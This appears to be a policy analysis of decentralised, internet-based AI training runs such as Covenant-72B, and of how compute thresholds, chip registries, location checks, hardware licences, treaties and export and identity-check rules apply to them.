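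Pluralis measured 3.08×10^22 FLOP for its own run, about a fifth more than the rule of thumb gives but well below 10^23. Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised run at the end of 2025 used 6×10^23 FLOP. This is higher than the table's figure, probably because Consilience continued training after the checkpoint listed there. On any of these figures, the biggest runs are large enough for the EU's general-purpose category but far below its systemic-risk threshold. Covenant-72B would have needed about 210 times as much compute to reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

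### How good the models are

*Covenant-72B* compares its model with two decentralised models and several trained in ordinary data centres. The benchmarks include MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in many subjects, on which guessing scores about 25%. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a passage.

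| Model | Where it trained | FLOP | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 4.8×10^23 | 67.1% | 56.8% | 80.6% |
| K2 (65 billion parameters) | Data centre | 5.5×10^23 | 65.5% | 53.8% | 82.9% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Data centre | 8.4×10^23 | 65.6% | 57.4% | 84.3% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Data centre | 8.4×10^22 | 41.7% | 45.1% | 76.2% |
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 6×10^22 | 32.7% | 44.8% | 70.3% |
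| Consilience | Internet | 2.9×10^23 | 24.2% | 31.1% | 63.7% |

Covenant-72B roughly matches LLaMA-2-70B with a little over half the compute. This is good evidence that a network can train a good model despite slow links and anonymous participants. It is weaker evidence that decentralised training is as efficient as centralised training, because the two models were trained on different data and Covenant's final phase used a higher-quality mixture that included examples of instructions and answers.

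The comparison models were also old. Meta released LLaMA-2 in 2023, more than two and a half years before Covenant-72B came out, and by then developers had learned to get much more from the same compute. The chat version of Covenant-72B scored 26.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, which was higher than the other chat models in the comparison but far below leading models. On easier school arithmetic, it scored 63.9%, while K2 scored 79.0%.

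In a fairer comparison, Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 is about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small model from the same period that took a similar amount of compute to train.

Avraham and colleagues measured Agora's efficiency directly. For the same total rated GPU speed, it processed 63% as much text as a cluster of H100s training Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size. The 37% loss mainly raises the cost of training, since a network can make up for it with more machines or more time.

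They also compared the model's loss with that of a reference run on a dedicated cluster. The reference did slightly better, though it covered only 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. It used the same compression as Pluralis-8B, so the small difference reflects unreliable machines and missed exchanges. The comparison does not measure any harm from the compression itself.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines better than pretraining, the main training run that it usually follows. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. Most of the GPU time goes into producing attempts, and the machines that do this don't need to exchange updates with one another. Each one downloads the current model, generates answers and sends back the text.

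The download is still large. A model with 32 billion parameters is 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and takes about 17 minutes to download at 500 megabits per second. But in asynchronous reinforcement learning, machines don't have to wait for it. While the new version downloads, they keep generating answers with one that is typically two to five updates old.

Prime Intellect used this method for INTELLECT-2, which Epoch AI described as the largest decentralised reinforcement learning run at the end of 2025. More than 800 nodes took part. The machines that generated answers used four times as much compute as those that updated the model, partly because the system discarded groups of answers that the model could learn nothing from.

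INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Alibaba had trained. A network can therefore end up with a much better model than it could have pretrained itself. How good that model can be depends on which models others have published as well as on how much compute the network can gather.

### Whether the growth can continue

Epoch AI thinks bandwidth is unlikely to limit decentralised training soon. It estimates that the compression in SparseLoCo would let INTELLECT-1's set-up handle a model eight times larger. A model that size also needs about eight times as much text, so the run would take 64 times as much compute. Exchanging updates while the GPUs keep working could raise compute by another factor of four. Multiplying INTELLECT-1's 6×10^22 FLOP by both factors gives 1.5×10^25, above the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Nobody has tested all these techniques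 together at that scale.

The harder problem is finding enough machines. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier models, such as xAI's Grok 4. Decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs were growing 5-fold. If both rates held, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five years. (Epoch AI says five and a half.)

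The dates for the legal thresholds depend heavily on the growth rate. Starting from Covenant-72B in March 2026:

| Growth in the largest decentralised run | Reaches 10^25 | Reaches 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 20-fold a year | March 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 5-fold a year | Early 2028 | Mid-2029 |

The slower rate fits recent experience better. Prime Intellect reported on INTELLECT-1 in December 2024, and Covenant-72B, released fifteen months later, used eight times as much compute. That is growth of about 5-fold a year, no faster than the frontier. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but Epoch AI's higher figure covers a period that began with very small projects, which can grow quickly. No larger decentralised run appears to have finished between July and early December 2026.

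Covenant's network would have to grow a great deal. Its published settings imply a speed of about 8.5×10^16 FLOP per second when all 20 places were full. At that speed, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take 3.7 years. Epoch AI put the network's speed at about ten times that, which is hard to reconcile with the settings. If each of the invented network's 300 owners brought eight B200 chips and worked at the same pace as Covenant's participants, its large run would take a little over six months.

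To judge how far such networks could grow, Epoch AI looks at two earlier projects that gathered computing power from the public:

- **Folding@home** is a volunteer project that simulates how proteins move. At its peak it reached 2.43×10^18 FLOP per second. In 100 days, a network of that speed could do a training run of about 2×10^25 FLOP, the size of the invented network's large run.
- **Bitcoin** rests on equipment worth about $30 billion. The same money would pay for roughly a gigawatt of AI data centre, enough for a run of 3×10^27 FLOP.

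Both comparisons make training large models on these networks look easier than it is. Folding@home's volunteers worked on separate pieces of a simulation and did not have to keep copies of a large model synchronised. Bitcoin's mining machines can't train AI models at all, so that comparison only concerns how much money token rewards can attract. Bitcoin miners also receive coins that already have a large market, whereas the founders of a new training network have to persuade people that its token will be worth something.

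Even a Bitcoin-sized network could not sustain the current trend for five more years. Growing 20-fold a year, the largest decentralised run would by then reach about 2×10^30 FLOP, more than 600 times what such a network could do. Epoch AI says growth could continue at the current rate for three to six years before reaching these ceilings, but its own figures leave room for a 50-fold to 5,000-fold increase, which would take only 1.3 to 2.8 years at that rate. This discrepancy does not affect its overall conclusion that decentralised training will not catch up with the frontier this decade.

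In principle, decentralised networks have plenty of chips to draw on. Epoch AI counted the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s worldwide at the end of 2025, and the largest data centre held under 2% of them. But chip owners can also rent to ordinary customers, and a network that uses chips less efficiently than those customers do can't afford to pay as much for each one.

Prime Intellect used a centralised cluster for INTELLECT-3, a larger reinforcement learning run than INTELLECT-2. Epoch AI considers the run's success a good sign for larger decentralised runs. But the choice of a centralised cluster suggests that a company able to train over the internet will still use a data centre when it can get one.

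The open-source project Marin made the same choice in August 2026. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes a model with 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are used for each word-fragment. The rule of thumb for compute uses the smaller number. A Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), puts the planned compute at 2.7×10^24 FLOP over about three months. That is nearly six times Covenant-72B's total, yet the run requires only eleven server systems with 72 GPUs each. Marin publishes its code, data and results as the run proceeds, so a project can work openly without spreading its machines across many sites.

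### How far away the frontier is

In calculating a gap of 1,000 times, Epoch AI assumes that a frontier model takes around 6×10^26 FLOP. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP. Some of them advanced the frontier. The 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

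Measured against 10^26, Covenant-72B is behind by a factor of about 210 instead of 1,000, and the gap is smaller still for the Claude models that used considerably less compute. But the statement covers only most of Anthropic's models. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov points out that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26. Other companies' training runs may also be larger.

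The smaller gap in compute does not bring Covenant-72B closer to Claude in ability, because Anthropic got far more out of each operation than outsiders had assumed. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. A training network that reached 10^26 FLOP with published methods would probably still produce a weaker model than Anthropic could.

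The disclosure changes what networks would need to catch up. If the gap were mostly in compute, they would need hundreds of times more chips. To the extent that the gap is in know-how, a leak or a published paper could close part of it quickly, because every network could copy the method at almost no cost. Nesov guesses that the latest methods give about three times as much ability per operation as those of a year earlier. He estimates that even with these methods, matching the first version of Fable would take about 10^26 FLOP, far more than any decentralised run has used.

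Kaplan's figure also affects where the legal thresholds should be. McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss some highly capable models, and that Anthropic had recommended lowering it to 10^25 since June. The invented network's large run is below California's current threshold but would be above the one Anthropic proposes.

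## Whether compute governance works without a single operator

Sastry and colleagues based the case for compute governance on four properties. Authorities can detect large amounts of compute, cut off access to it and measure it, and a handful of companies control its supply. All four hold best when one company trains a model in one large building. When the machines belong to hundreds of people, detection and shutdown become much harder, and measurement requires someone who can see the whole training run. The supply of chips stays just as concentrated.

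### Finding the machines

The large H100 cluster that Sastry and colleagues gave as an example draws about 1.25 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, eight chips draw 10 kilowatts, and a restaurant kitchen can easily draw more. Newer chips draw more, but not enough to make a single server stand out. If each of the invented network's 300 owners had eight chips, the network would draw about 3 megawatts, but the owners live in 40 countries, so no electricity company would see the total.

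Power use is also weak evidence of what a computer is doing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, gives the example of the language model BLOOM, whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That is a steady load of 150 kilowatts, which a climate simulation could also produce. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would misclassify other work as AI training.

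Cloud companies can look more closely, because they also see network traffic and how hard each chip is working. Software using such signals has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but if training is rare, most of the jobs it flags can be false positives. Suppose 100 of 10,000 jobs are AI training and the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job. It would flag 95 training jobs and 495 others, so about five in six flags would be false. Ansari adds that accuracy falls when several providers each host part of a run.

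In *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue that worries about detection are overstated. They say only about a dozen companies own data centres that could supply the compute for a frontier model, even if the work were spread over many sites, and governments can track those companies' chip purchases. The sites would still be large, and connecting them would take fibre-optic construction that is hard to miss.

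This is a good answer to the worry that OpenAI or Google might escape notice by using five data centres instead of one. It is less convincing for training networks, which use the existing internet and whose members may buy one server each. The article's example of what the new methods could do was a model with 10 billion parameters, and Covenant-72B has since reached about seven times that size. The argument about scale still holds, because anyone training at the frontier needs so many chips that somebody will notice the purchases. Authorities could still miss smaller runs, which are the only kind that training networks have managed.

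Transformer also reported that this might change, because companies that rely more on reinforcement learning may have less need for large sites and special cables.

A permissionless network is easier to detect than a secret company project in one respect, because it has to attract strangers. Covenant-72B's participants registered on a public blockchain, and the invented network's token holders vote on each run before it begins. An authority could learn about such a run from the network's website, but it still wouldn't know who owned the machines or where they were.

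### Stopping a run

The owner of a GPU can always unplug it, and a court can order an owner in its own country to do so. But stopping a run this way takes the cooperation of many countries. The hypothetical network has seven or eight owners per country on average. If one country ordered all of its owners to stop, the network would lose about 2.5% of its compute, and a six-month run would take roughly five days longer. If countries with half of the owners acted together at the start, and nobody new joined to replace the lost machines, the run would take a year.

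According to Kryś and colleagues, if a true peer-to-peer network, in which machines coordinate directly with one another, lost some of its machines, the rest would reorganise themselves and carry on. Replacements would get the model and their instructions from other members. The decentralised AI community calls this the "no off-switch" problem, which had no clear solution in mid-2025.

The problem also applies to running models after training. Someone who downloads a large open-weight model still needs expensive, specialised chips to run it for many users, and most of those chips are in data centres that authorities can find. Kryś and colleagues point out that a peer-to-peer network could supply this computing power too, which would remove the remaining point of control.

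Neither of the two 2026 runs reached this stage. Pluralis-8B depended on its developer's machines, and Covenant-72B depended on a validator and Cloudflare's storage. For now, an authority that wants to stop a run should start with the few parties that coordinate it instead of the many that supply the GPUs. This will work less well as developers replace these central parts, which several intend to do. Any order to stop a run also has to arrive before anyone publishes the weights.

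### Adding up the total

A chip's speed is as easy to look up in someone's home as in a data centre, but the EU and California set their thresholds for the whole training run, and each owner knows only about their own machine.

Whoever plans a training run usually knows the total compute it will use. Outsiders can estimate the total from the number of parameters and the amount of training text, and Covenant-72B's developers published both. In the invented network, token holders approve a proposal that fixes the model's design and data, so anyone can estimate the total before training starts. An open network's compute use may therefore be easier to estimate than that of a company that keeps these figures secret.

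This works only if the published figures are true, and regulators also rely on companies to report accurate figures. Ansari observes that the EU, the US under President Biden's order and the UK all relied on developers' own figures, and that none had set up an independent technical way to check them.

Developers could also deliberately evade a reporting limit through compute structuring, which means splitting a training run into parts that each stay below the limit. This resembles structuring in banking, where someone divides a large cash deposit into small ones that the bank does not have to report.

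Splitting a training run across cloud companies does not change the total compute counted under the EU or California thresholds. It can defeat rules that make each company report its own large customers, because each company sees only its share of the run. Kryś and colleagues think the new training methods make such splitting much more feasible, though they are unsure how likely anyone is to try it. Cloud companies would need to share information to detect it, and Kryś and colleagues judged that work on customer checks and monitoring was moving too slowly. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, modelled training on scattered hardware and found that such runs could exceed existing compute thresholds, at a higher cost than in a data centre.

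One proposed remedy, which Ansari takes from work by Janet Egan and Heim, is for each provider to count the chip-hours a customer uses. The provider would raise a warning when the count reached a set fraction of a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Providers would have to combine their counts to catch a customer who used several of them.

This remedy fits training networks badly because each owner runs the software on their own machine and doesn't sell computing power to a particular customer. The networks also split the work for practical reasons, not to stay under reporting limits. A rule against splitting a training run with intent to evade therefore wouldn't apply to them, and a rule against all splitting would also apply to universities that pool their GPUs.

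### Dean Ball's case against thresholds

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, thinks compute thresholds are a poor basis for lasting regulation even without decentralised training. In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he argues that a fixed threshold covers more and more small developers as compute gets cheaper. Raising the threshold to spare them means missing powerful models, because developers also learn to get the same ability from less compute. For example, he says GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters when OpenAI launched it in March 2023. Eighteen months later, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on key benchmarks.

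Reasoning models add to the difficulty because a threshold for training compute does not count the computing power they use to answer questions. OpenAI's o1 gave better answers when it used more computing power on each question. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, was meant to regulate the next generation of models, but Ball thought it would have covered neither of the first two o1 models.

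Ball also saw decentralised training as a problem for compute governance. If a rule makes data centres identify customers who use more than a certain amount of compute, people know how small to keep each part of a run to avoid it. Ball did not expect OpenAI to exploit this, and he considered a run on millions of personal computers unlikely. But he expected decentralised training to improve because large companies, startups, universities and Chinese developers would all benefit from it.

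Anthropic later disclosed that some of its frontier models used less than 10^26 FLOP, which supports the dilemma and is what Ball would have predicted. Experts also disagree about whether to raise or lower the thresholds. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's systemic-risk line from 10^25 to 10^26, while Anthropic wants a threshold of 10^26 lowered to 10^25. Raising the EU line would spare smaller developers, but the invented network's large run would no longer be presumed to pose a systemic risk. Lowering California's threshold would extend its frontier law to many less capable models.

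Later versions of SB 1047 added a minimum cost of $100 million to the test, which was meant to escape the dilemma. As compute gets cheaper, $100 million buys more of it, so the compute threshold rises without a new law. This protects small developers but doesn't address efficient models. It would also be awkward to apply to a training network that pays in tokens, because their price could halve during the run.

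Ball's argument is strong against relying on a FLOP figure alone, though he accepts that such a figure can identify the few largest companies for a while. The argument is weaker against other parts of compute governance, such as export bans on types of chip and checks on where chips are, because these do not depend on how much compute anyone has used for training.

### The supply of chips

The GPUs in a training network come from the same few manufacturers as everyone else's, so Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain relevant. Low-communication training lets developers spread their chips out, but the training still takes at least as much computing power as before.

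Kryś and colleagues give two more reasons why scarce chips will continue to favour large companies. Those companies can adopt any useful technique that the networks invent. The most advanced chips are also too expensive for most people because of their very fast memory, which often accounts for nearly half the cost. Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls should pay more attention to this memory and to the links inside a server, because the new methods reduce the need for fast links between distant machines.

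The US Congress is still trying to govern compute by restricting the supply of chips. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) describes a defence bill released on 8 December. According to Chris McGuire, a former White House official, the bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Covenant-72B's developers expected participants to have the B200, which is a Blackwell chip.

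Export controls can slow the growth of these networks, but they are unlikely to prevent another model the size of Covenant-72B. They apply to future sales, so they have limited effect on a network that is already running. The world already has millions of AI chips, and the invented network needs only about 2,400 B200s for its large run. The controls also cover chips but not finished models, so someone in a country that cannot buy B200s could still download a model trained on them elsewhere.

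Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, argues that AI compute should not be treated as a separate category because it is ordinary distributed computing, made up of processors, networks, software and data that people combine for many purposes. If he is right, a government that wants to control AI through the machines it runs on would have to supervise computing in general, including the work of people who have nothing to do with AI.

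The strength of this objection depends on the chip. Many contributors to Pluralis-8B used gaming cards, which other people use for games and video editing. A rule strict enough to track those cards would apply to a great many homes. Servers with eight B200s are expensive, sold by few companies and used mainly for AI, so officials can regulate them without regulating every computer. Regulating these servers will achieve less if networks become able to train good models on ordinary machines.

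### Registries and location checks

Some proposals attach duties to the chip that apply no matter who uses it. The simplest is a registry, a list of advanced chips and their owners that sellers update whenever a chip changes hands. In the case of the invented network, an authority could learn from the registry that a certain person in Poland owns eight B200s, but not that the person had joined the network, because blockchain accounts do not include chips' identification numbers. On a GPU marketplace, the registry would identify the owner of a machine but not the customer using it.

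A registry is less intrusive than monitoring what people compute, but the government would still learn who has powerful hardware and where they keep it. The list would also be useful to thieves. No general public registry exists yet.

Location verification checks where a chip is now. In the ping-based version, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A 10-millisecond round trip allows at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Congestion can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer.

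This would reveal very little about a training network. The server's records would show that 2,400 chips were in 40 countries, presumably the ones where their owners had lawfully bought them, but not that the chips were working on the same model.

The technology to check where AI chips are exists, but nobody has used it to police exports on a large scale. Two people with knowledge of Google's operations told Reuters that the company already tracks the location of its own AI chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, points to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100.

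The chip industry has been less encouraging in public. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's interview with Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's inquiry. In December 2025, however, the company had announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that monitors chips across data centres and could indicate which country they were in.

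The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that ping-based checks protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. That is plausible for the ping itself, which gives only a rough location. The greater risk comes from records that link each location to a named user.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Chip Security Act would require security checks on advanced AI chips that leave the country. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, according to the committee's announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The bill-tracking page *Chip Security Act* on wtfvote.us lists the vote as 42 to 0.

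The Act then became part of the annual defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that House and Senate negotiators had agreed on 8 December. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) confirms that the House bill includes the Act and cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days. The House had not voted as of 8 December, so the Act was not yet law.

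The version that the House committee approved in March gives the Commerce Department a year to impose the checks. Its central requirement, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), is a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. The department could accept pings, on-site inspections, or a company's certificate that all its chips are accounted for. Rehman objects that the inspections must be "periodic" but need not be random, so owners may know when inspectors are coming.

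An earlier version, the US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would also let the department keep a registry of each exported chip's location and current user. (An ANS is an amendment that replaces the whole text of a bill.) Companies with export licences would have to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place or that someone had diverted it to a different user or tampered with it.

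On those terms, the law would reach only part of the invented network. It would not cover chips that never left the US. The draft also does not direct the department to cover chips that manufacturers don't market for AI data centres, which would leave out most gaming cards. The remaining chips would pass the check if they were at their licensed locations.

The record of users is harder to apply. An owner who joins a training network and runs its software on their own machine probably remains the machine's user, but renting it to a stranger through a GPU marketplace may give it a new user. The draft leaves unclear whether a short rental counts as a diversion, and the defence bill covers remote access through a separate licence requirement.

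The Act aims to stop smuggling, mainly to China, and could succeed without making training networks any easier to govern. The 2025 draft also says that it does not direct the department to require a "kill switch" or any other mechanism that might hinder a chip's operation, so an authority could learn that a chip was in the wrong country and still be unable to turn it off.

### Licences built into the hardware

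Some researchers want chips that need permission to keep working. In one design that Ansari reviews, each chip contains thousands of small security circuits with a computing allowance that falls as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the circuits block essential functions until the owner installs a new licence, which the chip checks by its cryptographic signature.

Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use less than 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Having so many provides redundancy, but they would be spread across the chip, with no single enclosure protecting them all.

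Another design puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof case, where it monitors all instructions and data going to and from the AI chip. This design is easier to protect, but a fault in that processor could affect everything, and nobody has established how much it would slow the chip. A cheaper option would adapt the counters that H100s already use to measure their own activity. Ansari considers this the weakest option against a determined opponent, because engineers designed those counters to find faults, not to resist tampering.

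Counting each chip's operations would not be enough to measure a training run spread across many machines. In the invented network's large run, each of the 2,400 chips would record about 8×10^21 FLOP, but nothing in its record would show that the others were training the same model, so someone would have to connect the records. A licence could require owners to name the run they were joining, and a guarantee processor might detect which machines were exchanging updates.

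Licences could do more to restore the power to stop a run. An authority that controlled them could refuse renewals, and the chips would stop wherever they were, without a court order in each country. The risks to privacy and independence would also be greater. Whoever issued the licences could switch off a hospital's computers or another country's research centre. A guarantee processor that saw all of a chip's data would be an attractive target for spies.

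None of this is ready for use. Ansari says on-chip metering still needs research and cites an estimate that leading chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop it. It would then take about four more years for enough of the new chips to be in use, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Networks could keep using older chips in the meantime. All such schemes also depend on chip manufacturing being concentrated, and Ansari warns that this may not last much longer than the development would take.

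Some politicians want to try this anyway. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he planned to introduce a bill in 2027 requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs. A system would verify the licence before a chip could connect.

### A treaty that registers small clusters

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, has drafted an international treaty that addresses scattered training. According to Rahman, who works there, member countries would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and monitor training between 10^22 and 10^24. They would also ban fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, above 10^23.

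| Training run | FLOP | Under the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 2.6×10^22 | Allowed, with monitoring |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8×10^23 | Allowed, with monitoring |
| Invented network, small run | 5×10^23 | Allowed, with monitoring |
| Marin 535B (planned compute) | 2.7×10^24 | Banned |
| Invented network, large run | 2×10^25 | Banned |

The treaty would apply these limits partly through the hardware. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, and authorities would monitor it. The threshold is set far below the size of a typical AI data centre to make training across many small clusters difficult.

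The registration requirement would cover many of the people who supply today's largest training network. Covenant-72B's developers expected each participant to provide eight B200s. By Nvidia's published speeds, a B200 is a little over twice as fast as an H100, so eight of them equal about 18 H100s. Authorities in member countries would know who owned these machines and could ask what they were being used for. A Pluralis-8B contributor with a single gaming card would not have to register.

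The same limit would cover university laboratories and small companies with two or three servers, most of which will never take part in a dangerous training run. They would have to accept monitoring of their work, which might include confidential research. Supporters can reply that a higher limit would leave scattered training unmonitored, and that monitoring is a small burden compared with the danger, if they are right about it.

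No government has adopted the draft. If some did, its effect would depend on how many others joined, because a permissionless network would keep accepting GPU owners from every country that stayed out.

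## Identity checks and export rules for those who rent out GPUs

A chip registry would show an authority who owns a machine but not who is using it. A know-your-customer (KYC) duty could fill that gap by requiring businesses to verify customers' identities before serving them. Banks have long had such duties. Since 2021, US officials and legislators have tried several times to impose similar duties on cloud companies, and some data centres are now expected under export rules to find out who their customers are.

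Identity checks and export rules assume that one company owns the computers, takes the order and receives the money. A GPU marketplace can split these roles among several parties, and a training network may have no customer to identify.

### Who counts as the cloud provider

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 in January 2021 in response to foreign hackers' use of American servers. The order broadly defines infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the renting out of raw computing capacity. An IaaS product "provides processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources" and lets the customer run "software that is not predefined". A US provider is "any United States Person that offers any Infrastructure as a Service Product".

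The definition sets no minimum size, and a provider need not be a company. On Akash, each GPU owner decides which requests to bid on, sets a price and runs the customer's container, so an American with one spare GPU seems to be offering an IaaS product. Overclock Labs, the company behind Akash, is harder to classify because it runs a rental website but is not a party to the leases.

io.net looks much more like a provider, because customers order clusters from the company itself. The owner of the machine is closer to a subcontractor. Even so, the order does not say that a chain of suppliers can contain only one provider, so both might qualify.

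A training network fits the definition badly. Its GPU owners run the network's own program and receive tokens for the results. Nobody can run software of their choice on an owner's machine. The person who proposed the run comes closest to being a customer, but they cannot log in to the machines or use them for anything else.

Six US measures bear on rented GPUs, and they differ a great deal in legal force:

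| Measure | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13984 (2021) | Tells the Commerce Department to write identity-check rules for IaaS | In force, but puts no duty on cloud companies by itself |
| Proposed IaaS rule (January 2024) | Identity checks on foreign customers, and reports on large foreign training runs | Dormant; apparently never finalised |
| California's SB 1047 | Customer checks by operators of very large computing clusters | Vetoed in September 2024 |
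| Commerce Department guidance (May 2025) | Warns that supplying chips for AI training may require an export licence | Stands as guidance on existing rules |
| Remote-access rule (November 2026) | Requires licences for chips that supply a lot of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access itself | Passed by the House of Representatives; not law |

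### Identity checks that never took effect

The Commerce Department's proposed rule of January 2024 would have required US providers to run a "customer identification program". Providers would have had to work out which customers were foreign, which in practice means asking all of them. For each foreign customer, they would have collected a name, address, email address, telephone number, payment details and the IP addresses used to connect.

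Executive Order 13984 accounts for cryptocurrency by including a "virtual currency wallet or wallet address identifier" in its list of payment details. (A wallet is the software or device that holds the keys to someone's tokens, and its address works like an account number.) The wallet address is one item on the list and does not replace a name.

The proposal also covered resellers, who rent capacity from a cloud company and rent it out again. A US cloud company would have had to make sure that its foreign resellers checked their own customers, and to stop supplying any reseller that did not.

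The other half of the proposal would have required providers to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. This duty came from President Biden's 2023 AI order, which set a temporary test for which models counted until the Commerce Department wrote its own. A model counted if it needed more than 10^26 operations and was trained on machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter", with links of over 100 gigabits per second and a combined peak speed of 10^20 operations per second.

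A training network of any size fails this test because its machines are not in one data centre. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports. He left Executive Order 13984 in place, so the Commerce Department could still revive the identity checks.

California's SB 1047 would have put similar duties on anyone operating a "computing cluster". When a customer rented enough capacity to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, assess whether the customer planned such a training run, and be able to shut down the customer's work promptly.

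The bill defined a cluster as machines "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 gigabits per second", with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. "Transitively" means that machines count as connected even if they are linked only through other machines. Unlike Biden's order, the bill did not require the machines to be in a single building, but it still required fast links. The invented network meets neither the networking nor the speed requirement, because its owners' internet connections are far too slow and its 2,400 B200 chips have a combined peak speed of about 5.4×10^18, or one-eighteenth of the minimum.

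SB 53, the frontier AI law that California passed the year after the veto, left the cluster duties out.

### How export rules came to cover rented chips

Export controls were developed for goods and technology that cross borders, but a rented GPU stays where it is. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, advised that a company supplying computing capacity was not exporting anything. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) quotes BIS as saying that "the provider of the computational capacity would not be the 'exporter'" when a user exports data produced with it.

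That opinion covered grid as well as cloud computing, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Grid computing, a precursor of today's training networks, links separately run computers to work on a shared task. The opinion left the customer responsible for any export, which is little help when the customer is identified only by an anonymous wallet.

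BIS tightened its position in May 2025. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, its guidance warned that access to advanced chips for AI training could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Supplying such access could therefore require a licence under BIS's "catch-all" controls, which depend on what a supplier knows about the end use. The guidance did not ban renting chips to ordinary Chinese companies. In July 2026, Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) said that data centres in parts of Southeast Asia and the Middle East were still generally free to rent chips to these companies, and that a line of business had grown up around it.

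The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips when the supplier knows that they are going to a data centre that will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to companies that have their headquarters, or a parent company's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The rule does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use.

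If a data centre abroad begins serving such customers, even long after the sale, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, needs a licence. Data centres that were already serving them before the rule came out have 90 days to get one, until 17 February 2027.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. A chip's TPP is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A B200 can do about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 2,250 × 16 = 36,000. Exceeding the limit takes 334 B200s.

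| Equipment | TPP | Share of the 12 million limit |
|---|---|---|
| One RTX 4090 gaming card | 5,300 | 0.04% |
| One owner with eight B200s | 288,000 | 2.4% |
| Covenant-72B with all 20 places filled | 5.8 million | 48% |
| The invented network, 300 owners with eight B200s each | 86.4 million | 720% |

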